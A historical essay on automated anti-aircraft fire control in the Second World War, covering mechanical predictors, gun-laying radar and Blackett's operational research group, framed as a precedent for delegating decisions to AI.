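# Automated Fire Control and Sensing in the Second World War as a Precedent for Delegating Decisions to AI

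## Why anti-aircraft gunnery needed machines, and what delegation means here

Anti-aircraft fire control is the work of pointing guns at aircraft and timing the shells to burst close enough to do damage. When the Second World War began, crews did most of this by eye, hand and telephone, helped by mechanical calculators that each needed several operators. By 1945 Britain and the United States had given much of the work to machines. Radar sets followed aircraft through cloud and darkness, computers (called predictors in Britain and directors in the United States) worked out where to aim, and small radio sets inside the shells triggered the explosion near the target. Two new fields developed partly from work on these guns. They were operational research, the scientific study of military operations from their recorded results, and cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study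 of control and communication in animals and machines.

Anti-aircraft defence in the Second World War is worth studying because it is an early, large case of automation that an enemy tested constantly. Armed forces rarely find out in peacetime whether their methods work. General Frederick Pile, who led Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command, recalled in a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1947) that aircraft in the pre-war night exercises had flown with their navigation lights on.

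### The gunnery problem

A shell slows down as it climbs, and those fired by the heavy guns of the 1930s often took 15 or even 30 seconds to reach a bomber. The aircraft keeps moving during this time of flight, so the crew has to aim ahead of it by a distance called the lead. An aircraft flying at 100 miles per hour needs a lead of about 750 yards if the shell takes 15 seconds to arrive. At 250 miles per hour and 30 seconds, the lead grows to about 3,660 yards. A wartime film in the catalogue of the Imperial War Museums (IWM) gave audiences a similar figure of two miles for how far a plane can travel while the shell climbs to its height.

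Gunners had always aimed ahead of moving targets, but ships move slowly compared with shells. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener attributed the new difficulty to the speed of aircraft, which was an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them. He thought this had made the older methods of directing fire obsolete even before the war.

An aircraft is small and its vulnerable parts are smaller, so crews of heavy anti-aircraft guns did not count on a direct hit. They used a time fuze, which a crew member set before loading to burst the shell after a chosen number of seconds. Every shot therefore needed a direction, an elevation and a fuze setting. The most common American type of fuze burned a train of powder, which burned more slowly in thin air. The US War Department's gunnery manual, *Antiaircraft Artillery* (1940), lists a burst time of 12.7 seconds at an altitude of 3,200 yards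 and 15.0 seconds at 6,200 yards for the same fuze setting.

In one of the manual's examples, a bomber approaches at an altitude of 4,200 yards. When the gun fires, the bomber is 5,400 yards away, measured along the ground, and 38 degrees above the horizon. The shell needs 13.1 seconds to reach it, and in that time the bomber comes 1,365 yards closer and rises to 46 degrees. Gravity bends the shell's path downward, so the barrel must point higher, at about 51 degrees, which is about 13 degrees above where the crew sees the aircraft when they fire. Shells also leave this gun a little more slowly than its printed tables assume, there is a headwind of 22 miles per hour, and the air is slightly thin. Without correction, these would together put the shell 110 yards short and 64 yards low. The shell also drifts sideways because it spins. It averages about 440 yards a second on this path, so even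 with perfect aim, a fuze that was off by one second would misplace the burst by hundreds of yards.

There is a circle in the calculation too. Write *P* for the aircraft's present position, *V* for its velocity, *F* for its future position and *t* for the time of flight. Then

*F* = *P* + *V* × *t*, where *t* is the time a shell takes to reach *F*.

The future position *F* and the time of flight *t* depend on each other. One can find them by guessing *t*, working out *F*, looking up the true time of flight to *F*, and repeating until the guessed and true times agree. A person can do this on paper, but *P* will have changed by the time they finish.

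The formula also assumes that the pilot holds a straight course at a steady speed. The War Department defended this assumption by arguing that a pilot is about as likely to turn left as right, and that a bomber generally has to fly straight near its objective to aim its bombs. By the manual's own figures, though, aircraft could turn through 90 degrees in less than 15 seconds, which is within the flight time of one shell. Wiener objected that a pilot has every reason to fly straight until the first shell bursts, and much less reason afterwards. *Some Problems and Achievements of Anti-Aircraft Gunnery during the Battle of Britain* (1941), a report by the 6th Anti-Aircraft Division, which guarded the coast from Lowestoft to Worthing, describes German bombers under fire first climbing steadily on the same course, then opening out their formation, and under heavy fire scattering in different directions.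 A straight-line prediction was therefore most accurate for the opening rounds, so gunners needed it early.

### Why slide rules and telephones were too slow

In an American battery of the mid-1920s, observers telephoned their measurements to an officer. He entered them by hand into a central calculating device, read off the results and telephoned them to the guns. Every handover took time and risked a misheard number.

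The War Department reckoned that coast gunners firing at ships could tolerate 20 to 40 seconds of "dead time" between observing and firing without much loss of accuracy. A bomber flying at 250 miles per hour would cover 2,400 to 4,900 yards in that time. If it passed straight over a battery of 3-inch guns at 15,000 feet, it would stay within their range for at most two and a half minutes. The defenders had even less time to fire usefully, because they wanted to hit the bomber before it dropped its bombs and had to allow for each shell's time of flight.

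The guns could also fire far faster than people could calculate. A mobile 3-inch gun could fire 25 rounds a minute, or one every 2.4 seconds, and each round needed new aiming figures because the aircraft had moved since the last. The crew could not rely on watching the bursts and correcting their aim. With a time of flight of 15 seconds, a gun firing at that rate would have about six shells in the air before the first one burst, all aimed with the same error. The War Department's ideal was "instantaneous and continuous" measurement and calculation, and it ruled out sending aiming figures to the guns by voice except in an emergency.

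A battery could avoid the calculation by firing a barrage, which used figures worked out beforehand to put a curtain of shells across the path the enemy would probably take. This wasted a great deal of ammunition. Aimed fire needed a machine that continuously took in the aircraft's position and gave out direction, elevation and fuze setting.

### The engagement chain

Shooting at an aircraft takes ten steps, which make up the engagement chain. The table lists them for a heavy battery of about 1940 with a predictor, firing at an aircraft its crew could see.

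| Step | The question at that step | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | Lookouts, early radar, and plots of raids telephoned from air force headquarters |
| Identify | Is it hostile? | The officer in charge of the guns |
| Decide to fire | Should this battery engage it? | The same officer |
| Track | Where is it now? | People at telescopes, and one at a range or height finder |
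| Predict | Where will it be when the shell arrives? | The predictor, with a crew to work it |
| Aim | Is the barrel pointing there? | Gunners turning handwheels to match pointers |
| Set the fuze | How many seconds to the burst? | A gunner, using the predictor's figure |
| Fire | Is it time to shoot? | An officer or sergeant giving the word |
| Burst | When does the shell explode? | The time fuze, running out |
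| Judge the result | Did it work, and what should change? | Officers and observers watching the sky |

The sequence was less strict in practice than on paper, and a good crew was tracking well before anyone decided to fire. *AK-AK ACCURACY*, a newspaper report of December 1940, describes how people and machine shared the work. The crew feed height, speed and other data into the predictor, nicknamed "the sausage machine". A man standing at it says "Fire", a sergeant shouts the order, and the guns go off.

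Machines entered the middle of the chain first. At the start of the chain, British rules left the decision to fire to the gun position officer, who commanded the site. The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division recorded that by day he could engage an aircraft if he had identified it as hostile beyond reasonable doubt or if it had committed a hostile act. At night, the aircraft also had to have failed to give the recognition signals. He had to cease fire when British fighters closed in. The division admitted that under these rules crews had sometimes fired late, or not at all, because they could not recognise an aircraft in time. It blamed the standard of training and wanted people to get better at recognition.

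Judging the result was the weakest step, and this weakness affects nearly every figure about wartime gunnery. The usual measure of efficiency was rounds per aircraft, meaning shells fired divided by aircraft shot down. Over the first fourteen months of the war, the division counted 298 rounds from its heavy guns for each aircraft claimed at seen targets, and 2,444 for unseen targets and barrages. The gap is so wide that it very probably reflects a real difference, but the absolute numbers are less reliable because they rest on claims. The British official historian who later printed the report pointed out that German records seldom separate losses to guns from other losses, and that claims on all sides were well above the true figures during heavy fighting.

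### Feedback and servomechanisms

In several of the ten steps, one thing must follow another, as when a telescope follows an aircraft or a gun follows a predictor. These steps rely on feedback, which means measuring the error in a system's output and using that error to correct the output.

A servomechanism is a powered device that uses feedback to make a shaft, an aerial or a gun follow a commanded position. Power steering in a car is a familiar example. When the driver turns the steering wheel, the road wheels lag behind for an instant. A valve responds to the mismatch by admitting oil under pressure, which turns the road wheels. As they catch up, the mismatch shrinks, the valve closes and the push stops. The driver supplies the command but very little of the force. If the tyres meet more resistance, the mismatch and the push both last longer, and the wheels still end up roughly where the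 driver wants them. Wiener explained feedback using a similar device, the steam steering engine of a ship.

He also described how it fails. If the correction is too strong or arrives too late, the rudder overshoots. The next correction sends it even further the other way, until the mechanism oscillates wildly, which engineers call hunting. A gun weighing several tons is prone to hunting, which is one reason reliable powered gun control took years to build.

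A person can close the same loop. In many batteries, a gunner watched a dial with two pointers, one showing the direction the predictor had calculated for the gun and the other showing the gun's actual direction, and turned a handwheel until they matched. The gunner was a human servomechanism, using eyes and muscles to do what the valve and oil do in the car.

### What counts as delegation

That gunner moves the gun by hand but has no say in where it points, so a person's presence does not show that a person is making the decision. Delegation here means giving a step of the engagement chain to a machine so that no person makes the judgment each time it arises. By this definition, the choice of aiming point had passed to the predictor. A barrage fired on figures prepared beforehand also spares the crew a judgment, but it is not delegation because people made that judgment when they drew up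 the plan.

The kind of task a machine takes over matters as much as the number of steps it takes over. Calculations are the easiest to delegate. The predictor's arithmetic has a right answer, which engineers can check against printed firing tables without time pressure. When the predictor's output is wrong in combat, the cause is usually the measurements or the assumption that the aircraft will fly straight.

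Handing over perception is a bigger step, because when radar supplies the target's position in cloud or at night, the crew cannot check the reading by eye. They may be firing at a friendly aircraft or at an echo from something else, and the predictor will still calculate an accurate firing solution for it.

A machine can also control when an action happens. An ordinary time fuze does this only in a limited sense, because it counts off an interval that the predictor and the crew set before the shell leaves the gun. A proximity fuze does it more fully, because it bursts the shell when its own radio set detects something nearby, and by then nobody on the ground can alter or stop it.

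The last decision is whether to shoot down a particular aircraft. A mistake here can kill a pilot the guns are meant to protect, while mistakes in the other three mostly waste shells. In 1940 the British left this decision entirely to people. When gunners began firing at aircraft they could not see, the gun position officer could no longer identify targets by eye. Gunners then needed express permission to fire from the controller at the air force's group headquarters at Uxbridge, who could tell where the British fighters were.

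## Mechanical predictors and their crews, 1925–1941

The US Army began work on a predictor of its own in the mid-1920s. Its coastal artillery had borrowed the navy's practice of aiming many guns from one central instrument, and Major Thomas Wilson of the Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia adapted it for use against aircraft. In 1925 and 1926 the Sperry Gyroscope Company, a maker of gyrocompasses, built electrical links to replace the telephones in Wilson's system and in a similar one the army had bought from the British firm Vickers. Wilson died in 1927, and the army hired Sperry to combine the best features of the two systems.

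Sperry's first attempt, the T-4, had loose gearing and unreliable prediction mechanisms. Its successor, the T-6, passed the army's tests in 1930 and became the first predictor the army formally bought. At nearly every stage of the T-6's calculation, a crew member had to turn a handwheel. Later models automated more of this work.

A Sperry document of 1930, most likely by Earl Chafee, the engineer in charge, gave a strategic reason for automatic guns. Public fear of air raids might force a country at war to keep aircraft at home to guard its cities, and guns that could guard the cities instead would free those aircraft to attack.

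### How the T-6 worked

The T-6 took in three measurements. Two crew members tracked the aircraft through telescopes, one measuring its azimuth (compass direction) and the other its elevation (angle above the horizon). A separate height finder, whose operator lined up the images from two telescopes twelve feet apart, sent the aircraft's altitude by cable. The crew also set corrections by hand for wind, air density and the speed at which shells left the gun. The T-6 then sent an azimuth, an elevation and a fuze setting to as many as four 3-inch guns.

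An aircraft flying straight at a steady speed has constant northward and eastward speeds, but its azimuth and elevation change slowly when it is far away and quickly when it passes close by. To simplify prediction, the T-6 therefore converted these angles into a position on a flat map. Dividing the altitude by the tangent of the elevation gives the horizontal distance, and the azimuth splits that distance into northward and eastward parts. Slides and shafts inside the case reproduced the aircraft's movement to scale.

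Two operators then found the aircraft's velocity from its change of position, one working north–south and the other east–west. The machine multiplied each velocity by the shell's time of flight, added the result to the present position and converted the sum back into angles for the guns.

The predictor still had to allow for the path of the shell. Gunners normally looked this up in printed firing tables, but Sperry built the tables into cone-shaped metal parts called ballistic cams. Each cam turned to match one quantity, a pin slid along it to match another, and the height of the surface under the pin gave the answer. The T-6 had eight cams, which supplied the time of flight, the extra elevation needed to offset gravity, and the corrections for wind, air density and shell speed. Sperry made a new set of cams to adapt the machine to another gun.

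### The loop between position and time

The T-6 had to calculate the target's future position and the shell's time of flight together, because each depended on the other. An operator entered a rough time of flight when tracking began, and the machine used it to predict a position. Its cams then gave a better time of flight for that position, which was fed back into the prediction.

The numbers in this example are invented. An aircraft is 6,000 yards away horizontally, at an altitude of 3,000 yards. It flies straight towards the guns at 120 yards a second, about 245 miles per hour. The shell averages 500 yards a second. The first guess is the time a shell would need to reach the aircraft's present position, which is √(6,000² + 3,000²) ÷ 500, or 13.4 seconds.

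| Assumed time of flight (seconds) | Lead (yards) | Predicted horizontal distance (yards) | Time the shell needs to get there (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 | 1,608 | 4,392 | 10.6 |
| 10.6 | 1,272 | 4,728 | 11.2 |
| 11.2 | 1,344 | 4,656 | 11.1 |
| 11.1 | 1,332 | 4,668 | 11.1 |

A crew that fired on the first guess would aim about 276 yards too far ahead and set the fuze more than two seconds too long. Repeated correction shrinks the error quickly. If the assumed time is one second too long, the predicted position is 120 yards too close horizontally, which shortens the shell's path by about 100 yards and its flight by a fifth of a second. Each correction therefore leaves about a fifth of the previous error, with the opposite sign. The corrections converge because the aircraft is much slower than the shell, and they would converge more slowly against a faster aircraft. In the T-6 the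 shafts turned together, so the correction ran continuously while the aircraft moved.

### The constant-course assumption

The prediction depended on the aircraft holding its course, speed and altitude. If the pilot in the illustration begins to turn at six degrees a second as the gun fires, the aircraft will be about 750 yards from the burst when the shell explodes, however accurate the predictor's cams are. Aircraft could turn that fast, according to the War Department's own figures.

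A predictor could in principle measure the turn and allow for it, but only if the people at the telescopes tracked the aircraft very accurately. If the tracked position is 20 yards out in one of two readings taken four seconds apart, the velocity will be wrong by 5 yards a second, which moves the burst by about 55 yards over the shell's 11-second flight. Measuring acceleration takes at least three readings. With the same spacing, a 20-yard error in the middle one would look like an acceleration of 2.5 yards per second per second, which by itself would shift the aim by about 150 yards.

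Masson, in *Mechanical Analog Computers for Heavy Anti-Aircraft Artillery*, quotes Alfred Kuhlenkamp, a German army specialist, who wrote in 1943 that nobody had yet tracked targets steadily enough in the field to measure anything beyond velocity. Even so, designers slightly relaxed the assumption that a target would fly straight and level. Sperry's M-4 of 1939 allowed for a steady change of altitude, so it could follow a gliding bomber. In 1944 the Swiss firm Hasler added a setting for turning flight to a Hungarian predictor, but it assumed that the pilot would keep turning.

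Masson studied a Sperry machine that the Swiss army had bought for trials in 1935. An officer watched the bursts through a third telescope and ordered manual corrections. People could therefore still adjust the predictor's output, but only after the first shells had burst.

### Nine operators and their handwheels

The T-6 needed only three measurements, but it took nine people to operate, not counting the height finder's crew. Two of them followed the aircraft through telescopes. The other seven, by Masson's count, were human servomechanisms, each matching one pair of marks on a dial. Three more people did the same at each gun, for azimuth, elevation and fuze. A four-gun battery thus used 19 people to copy values from one part of the system to another. The work was also awkward, because the T-6 was a box about four feet square that rotated to follow the aircraft. Some of the crew rode on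 it, while the others shuffled along beside it on a fixed platform.

The operators did not always know what they were calculating. On the machine in Switzerland, one of them watched a dial for the aircraft's elevation and turned a handwheel until the machine's value matched the one from the telescope. The handwheel changed the machine's value for horizontal distance, so the operator was solving an equation for distance while appearing only to follow an angle. In the illustration above, the aircraft is at a height of 3,000 yards and 26.6 degrees above the horizon, so the two elevation values would match only when the distance reached 6,000 yards.

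Sperry used people for this partly because the electrical links between the instruments carried a signal but almost no power, so something else had to turn the heavy cams. Motors could do it, but they were prone to hunting, or oscillating around the correct position. Sperry also had mobilisation in mind. In a national emergency, the army would have to train large numbers of people quickly, and matching two marks required no calculation. The company's 1930 document called it "much easier to rely on a group of operators" who did nothing else. This argument suited Sperry because it presented the current limitations of its machines as an advantage.

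Sperry also insisted that the work took "little skill or judgment", which was probably an exaggeration. The incoming values fluctuated, and an operator who turned the wheel smoothly averaged them out. An operator could also ignore a pointer that was obviously wrong, which mattered because contradictory values could jam or damage the mechanism. Masson suspected that the smoothing made the calculation more accurate, but he thought only a complete working machine could settle the question. If he was right, replacing the operators with motors meant finding another way to filter the data.

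Army units found the predictors hard to use and did not train their crews properly, which pushed Sperry towards replacing operators with motors. The T-6 already had motors in two places where the T-4 had needed people. The specification for the T-8, which the army adopted in 1934, called for motors wherever possible, and Sperry fitted them with magnetic brakes to stop them oscillating. The motors cut the crew to four, with two at the telescopes and two matching the aircraft's velocity. Later models automated the velocity matching as well.

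Motors were better than people at some of this work. To convert the predicted map position back into angles, the Sperry machine in Switzerland adjusted an azimuth and a distance until they reproduced the position. Each adjustment changed both map coordinates, so two people turning separate handwheels would have kept undoing each other's corrections. Sperry instead used two motors, with relays that determined which error each motor corrected. German designers also came to rely more on motors. According to Masson's comparison, the Kommandogerät 36, which took 12 people to operate, had three motors, and its successor, the Kommandogerät 40, had 16.

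### Peacetime orders and wartime shortages

Before the war there was hardly any market for mechanical predictors. The army ordered twelve T-6s in 1931. Sperry developed nearly ten models before 1935 but never sold more than twelve of any one, and the average order was five. It charged the army only the cost of production and recovered some of the development costs through exports, especially to Russia. When one of its engineers sketched an electrical predictor in 1936, the company saw no buyers and didn't pursue the idea. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed it during the war.

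The army was just as careful with money for tests. In 1938 the Swedish firm Bofors offered to send its 40 mm light anti-aircraft gun for a trial, with staff at no charge and ammunition for about $20,000. McHugh (1944), in *History of the Americanization of the Bofors 40mm Automatic Antiaircraft Gun*, found that officials misread the firm's cable, believed the ammunition would cost more than ten times as much, and declined the offer. McHugh estimated that this delayed the gun's adoption by about two years.

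The story of powered gun drives is similar. In 1926 Sperry bought the rights to a device that could turn a weak signal into a powerful movement, and it fitted drives to a few guns. The army doubted their reliability, and work stopped for almost ten years. Sperry started again in 1939 with a hydraulic drive for the army's new 90 mm gun. According to a Sperry document of 1944, the drive was still being tested when reports from the Battle of Britain indicated that automatic gun pointing was "absolutely necessary". The army ordered drives for all its 90 mm guns, and Sperry delivered more than 3,500 in 1942 and more than 4,000 in 1943. As the seller, Sperry may have overstated what the reports said, but the orders and deliveries show how much demand had changed.

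The drives removed human delay and effort, but they changed the degree of delegation less than the numbers imply, because the predictor already determined where the gun pointed.

Predictors were hard to produce. To make a ballistic cam, a machinist drilled hundreds of small holes in a rough casting, each to within one ten-thousandth of an inch, and then ground and polished the surface down to the bottoms of the holes. Sperry built a machine to copy several cams at once from a master, but cams still limited the company's output of predictors. The M-7, which the army adopted in 1941, weighed 850 pounds and had about 11,000 parts. Sperry reluctantly brought in the Ford Motor Company as a subcontractor, but predictor production still lagged behind that of 90 mm guns well into 1942.

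Wartime tests also revealed serious flaws in the M-7's firing solutions, and Bell's electrical machine replaced it in 1943. Engineers had designed the M-7 carefully for a handful of peacetime buyers, and the result was hard to build in quantity and less accurate than it appeared.

Even with a perfect prediction, accuracy depended on the loading crew's timing. Sperry's engineers came to regard variation in the time crews took to set the fuze and load the shell as the largest remaining source of error. A slip of paper left in the Swiss army's manual for its Hungarian predictor listed the largest timing errors that would keep a burst within 25 metres of the right point. For a ten-second flight, the limit was about 0.06 seconds.

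American crews refused to use the automatic fuze-setters and loaders available to them, which they considered unreliable and a danger to their fingers. Britain introduced a fuze-setter for the 3.7-inch gun in 1943. General Pile reported in The London Gazette that the first version raised the rate of fire by about 50 per cent and later ones by more than 250 per cent, with much better accuracy. The Americans' refusal was therefore probably a reasonable response to a poor machine, and is weak evidence against automatic setting in general.

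### The Vickers and Kerrison predictors

Britain's heavy guns used the Vickers predictor, which dates from 1928. It worked directly with angles and their rates of change, without a flat map inside, and solved two linked equations containing twelve trigonometric functions. Masson lists no motors in it. It had a crew of six, and a British training film in the Australian War Memorial's *Vickers predictor* record sets out each member's duties.

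The crew of an Australian-built Vickers predictor could have figures ready for the guns within 50 seconds, according to Victorian Collections' *VICKERS No1 MK III A.A. PREDICTOR*. By Chafee's estimates for an American 3-inch battery, a bomber flying at 250 miles per hour would spend about one minute in the zone of effective fire. In perfect visibility, a crew could see it for well over two minutes, so 50 seconds was fast enough if they spotted it early.

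Light guns had a different problem because they fired small shells at low, fast aircraft, and the shells exploded only if they hit. The Ordnance Sergeant (1942), a US Army magazine, describes the older American method, in which observers watched the glowing trails of tracer shells and telephoned corrections to the gun crews through a switchboard. The British answer was the Kerrison predictor, which the Americans built as the M-5.

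Two operators tracked the aircraft through telescopes, which gave the machine the aircraft's direction and the rates at which the angles were changing. The predictor multiplied these rates by the time of flight and added the results to the present angles. This was cruder than Sperry's method, because the angles do not change at a constant rate even when an aircraft flies straight. The error mattered less for a light gun, whose shells took only about three seconds to reach the machine's maximum range of 2,800 yards. Electrical signals then controlled hydraulic drives that pointed the gun.

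The machine now did the arithmetic and the aiming, but both depended on the range, which the commander of the predictor crew estimated and set with a handwheel. The machine used it to work out the shell's time of flight. The magazine left this out when it called the system "completely automatic", apart from loading and firing, once the operators had the aircraft in their telescopes. Suppose an aircraft crosses at 120 yards a second, 1,800 yards away, and a shell takes two seconds to reach it. The correct lead is 240 yards. If the commander guesses a range of 1,500 yards, the machine will set a lead of 200 yards and the shells will pass about 40 yards behind the aircraft.

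The Kerrison still did well in trials. McHugh records that when the US Army tested a British Bofors gun in late 1940, observers were struck by the "marked superiority" of its fire control equipment. By December the army planned to use the Kerrison with its own 37 mm guns, and in February 1941 an official advised going ahead without waiting to settle the patents. The Kerrison was less accurate than the M-7 but easier to make. Sperry redesigned it for mass production and had two other companies, one of them a sewing machine maker, manufacture it.

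### Did light-gun crews go back to simpler sights?

Some accounts suggest that the British used the Kerrison predictor only briefly. According to Shuttleworth's *Bofors Quick Firing MkIII Gun*, a museum page about a surviving gun, the Kerrison replaced the gun's original sights but proved too complex because it needed a petrol generator, and a manual device called the Stiffkey sight then replaced it. If this is right, crews went back to deciding how far ahead of a target to aim after a machine had been doing it for them.

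The change was probably less complete than that. According to a volunteer-written article on Fandom, the Kerrison was used mainly at fixed sites, while field units kept their simple iron sights or received the Stiffkey sight from late 1943. If so, many field units had never depended on the predictor. Stokes (1941), in *Major Philip Stokes' Libya Military Report August 1941*, describes light guns in the desert travelling 300 to 500 yards out on the flanks of a moving column. A gun that had to open fire soon after stopping could not wait for its crew to set up a predictor, a generator and the cables between them.

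American practice supports the same conclusion. McHugh's list of equipment for the Bofors in late 1943 still includes the M-5 and its powered drive, along with direct sights on the gun in case the predictor or the power failed. In Britain, engineers developed several sights for the gun and perfected remote power control only near the end of the war, according to *40 mm Bofors Light Anti-Aircraft Gun*, a page on a Royal Artillery history site.

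The museum page and the wiki are later summaries, and neither shows how many British units gave up the predictor or whether their shooting improved. Most likely, some mobile units gave it up because its accuracy was not worth the time and equipment needed to set it up. Fixed sites had less reason to do so.

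## Gun-laying radar and operational research in Britain, 1940–1943

The predictors of 1940 needed a crew who could see the target. On 7 September the German air force began its main attack on London, and it soon did most of its bombing at night. According to *The Night Offensive Against London*, a chapter of the British official history, an average of about 160 bombers attacked the city each night until mid-November. General Pile received authority to raise the number of heavy guns in inner London from 92 to 199, but the extra guns did not help crews find the bombers.

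Until 11 September 1940, gunners could fire only at aircraft they had seen or detected. When that rule was lifted, they began firing barrages into the dark. The official historian thought London's guns capable of "little more than wild shooting" at this stage. Londoners had complained about how little gunfire they heard in the first raids, and they welcomed the noise. Airminded's *Friday, 13 September 1940* (2010), a historian's blog post on that day's Daily Mail, describes the barrage as front-page news for a second day.

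Gun crews had three makeshift ways to aim at a particular bomber in the dark. They could rely on searchlights to light it up, combine a rudimentary radar with a sound locator, or use sound locators alone. Air Marshal Sholto Douglas, who took over Fighter Command that November and with it operational control of Pile's guns, listed these methods in his despatch in The London Gazette. A sound locator was a set of listening horns that operators turned towards the engine noise, and the searchlights depended on it too. Sound takes about 16 seconds to travel 6,000 yards. A bomber flying at 250 miles per hour covers about 2,000 yards in that time, so the operators were pointing that far behind it.

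### Joining radar to the predictor

A radar set measures the distance to an aircraft almost instantly, even in cloud or darkness, by sending out radio pulses and timing their echoes. The army's gun-laying radar, known as GL, could track aircraft out to 40,000 feet. At first it supplied the predictor with only a compass bearing and a slant range (the straight-line distance from the set to the aircraft), but the predictor also needed the aircraft's height or its angle above the horizon.

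A mistake about an aircraft's height can cause a large error in its estimated distance along the ground. If the slant range is 6,000 yards and the aircraft is 4,000 yards up, it is about 4,470 yards away along the ground. A crew that believed the aircraft was 5,000 yards up would put it at about 3,320 yards, more than half a mile too close.

The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division described two ways around the problem. When searchlight beams crossed at roughly the right place without lighting up the aircraft, as often happened, the crew could point the predictor at the crossing and take the slant range from the radar. Without searchlights, they fed the predictor continuous bearings and slant ranges. Sites without radar got their figures from the gun operations room, the local headquarters that coordinated several sites. Engineers later produced an attachment that measured elevation, and the official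 historian put the accuracy of the set's height readings at about 1,000 feet. This was much better than guessing, but an error that size could still put a burst more than 300 yards from the bomber.

The predictor also needed smooth tracking, which its telescope operators normally provided, but early radar readings jumped about. According to a contributor to a BBC archive of wartime memories (earthhist, 2006), gunners at Derby Racecourse in 1941 marked each radar reading on a gridded board with the gun site at its centre. They then used the track to work out speeds for their Sperry predictor.

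Plotting a series of radar readings can reduce the error in predicting an aircraft's position, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the radar's bearings are typically off by one degree, which is 105 yards at a range of 6,000 yards, and the crew takes a reading every ten seconds. If they judge the aircraft's movement from the last two readings alone, and the shell takes 15 seconds to arrive, the burst will typically be about 300 yards off to one side. If they draw the best straight line through a full minute of readings and extend it, the error falls to about 100 yards. But this method relies on a stronger assumption, that the pilot flies straight during the minute of plotting as well as the shell's flight, which is more than five miles at 250 miles per hour.

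The gun-laying radar of 1940 automated less than its name suggests. It replaced the telescope, but operators still watched a display, followed the echo by hand and passed on their readings until the American SCR-584 introduced automatic tracking.

Accounts differ about when radar reached the guns. The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division had 21 sets in use at the start of the Battle of Britain and 35 by October. The official historian wrote that a few sets had reached the gunners by October, and Douglas wrote that they were beginning to arrive by 25 November. The later dates probably refer to sets that could measure an aircraft's height.

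According to all three accounts, there were too few radar sets. Pile had about 1,200 heavy guns when the raids began in earnest in July 1940, according to his despatch in The London Gazette, and other users wanted the same radars. Douglas's predecessor, Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, borrowed several to guide searchlights and night fighters south of London. Douglas then spread the sets out in a "carpet" meant to stretch from Kent to Bristol.

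### Blackett's group at the gun sites

The physiologist A. V. Hill recruited Pile's scientists. The best known was Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer who had advised the government on air defence since 1935. In September 1940 Blackett formed a research group for Anti-Aircraft Command. Many of the country's physicists were already working on radar development, so he recruited biologists and physiologists as well.

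Operational research was about a year old by then. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) dates the first section at a command headquarters to September 1939, when radar researchers under Harold Larnder moved to Fighter Command. They studied how reports from the coastal radar stations reached the controllers, and how people in between sorted and combined them. Blackett brought the same approach to the guns, studying the whole system at work, including the people.

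Laboratories had developed radar and predictors separately, so much of the group's early work was on connecting them. The scientists worked out plotting methods that a crew could use with the equipment it already had. The gunners at Derby also devised their own methods, and George Johnston, a lance sergeant there, is said to have written the drill that became standard for firing at unseen bombers. That claim rests on memories recorded some 60 years later, but the 6th Anti-Aircraft Division also praised the initiative behind methods for unseen targets and found that procedures varied between gun zones.

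The early sets were also difficult to calibrate. They used wavelengths of several metres, and the ground around the aerial reflected part of the signal, which distorted the measured elevation. Identical sets could therefore give different errors at different sites. The remedy was to spread wire netting around the set, so that the ground reflected evenly, and to compare the radar's readings with the known position of a target.

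Radar sets also gave poor results when people used them badly. Pile's command opened a radio school at Petersham, near London, to train selected officers and civilian scientists. According to his despatch in The London Gazette, they then lived and worked on the gun sites, advising the artillery officers. Many came straight from university. Several hundred scientists eventually served in the command, and Pile wrote that he never had enough.

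Blackett's group also studied how to share the scarce radars. If a city had 20 four-gun batteries but only ten radars, assigning each radar to one battery would leave 40 of the 80 guns without radar. Combining the batteries into ten eight-gun batteries would let all 80 guns use it, so the group recommended larger batteries. However, fewer sites would leave wider gaps between them, and a single broken radar would leave eight guns without measured positions.

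Blackett stayed only about half a year. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command, which flew patrols over the sea. The gunnery group later grew into the Army Operational Research Group, which worked on every kind of land warfare.

### From 20,000 rounds per aircraft to 4,000

Histories of operational research often credit Blackett's group with cutting the number of shells fired for each aircraft shot down from about 20,000 to about 4,000. The figures come from recollections that Blackett published after the war. Histories usually give them without the total number of shells fired, the total number of aircraft shot down or the exact dates.

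The figure of 20,000 rounds per aircraft cannot describe the start of the Battle of Britain, although some retellings place it there. According to wartime statistics, Anti-Aircraft Command as a whole fired 344 rounds per claimed aircraft in July 1940, 232 in August and 1,798 in September. These averages include light guns and daytime firing, but even the 6th Anti-Aircraft Division's figure for unseen targets and barrages was only 2,444. The 20,000 must therefore describe something narrower, probably heavy guns firing at night in the worst weeks, with a stricter count of aircraft destroyed.

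Independent support for an improvement comes from Douglas, who wrote in The London Gazette (1948) that the number of rounds needed at night "quickly improved" early in 1941 and soon surpassed the daylight standard of 1918. It is therefore fairly certain that there was an improvement, but less so that it was fivefold.

The cause is harder to establish. The command's figure rose almost eightfold between August and September 1940, when the bombers started coming at night. Nobody attributes that rise to a sudden decline in the gunners' skill. Since a change of target can affect the figure that much, a later fall could also have come from a change of target.

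The kind of firing also changed, from barrages towards aimed fire. In another invented example, aimed fire needs 3,000 rounds per aircraft shot down and barrages need 30,000. If the barrages' share of the shells falls from 90 per cent to 20 per cent, the overall figure drops from about 15,800 to about 3,700, a fall of more than three-quarters, although no crew is shooting any better. *Anti-Aircraft Guns*, a Wairarapa Times-Age report from January 1941, quotes a speaker who explained that crews were firing fewer barrages and more aimed shells. Radar made much of that switch possible, so the saving in ammunition was real, but it came from changing the kind of fire rather than from better aim.

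Kills were also difficult to count. Blackett recalled that coastal batteries seemed to need only about half as many rounds to shoot down an aircraft as inland ones. His group considered several technical explanations before finding that the difference came from how claims were checked. An inland battery's claim could be rejected if no wreck was found, but nobody could check for a wreck at sea. The coastal gunners were no better than the others, and crews everywhere were claiming about twice as many aircraft as they had destroyed.

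The claims for early 1941 look more believable. *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, the next chapter of the official history, reports that guns claimed 37 night bombers and fighters claimed 29 from January to March. At least seven more aircraft crashed after hitting balloon cables. The Germans lost 90 bombers in those months in all their day and night raids on Britain and its shipping, so the claims fit within the known losses. The guns claimed ten aircraft in December and about 12 a month over the next three months, so any large fall in the ratio of shells to claims after December must have come mainly from firing fewer shells. Bad weather, which kept many German bombers on the ground in January and February, probably helped reduce the firing.

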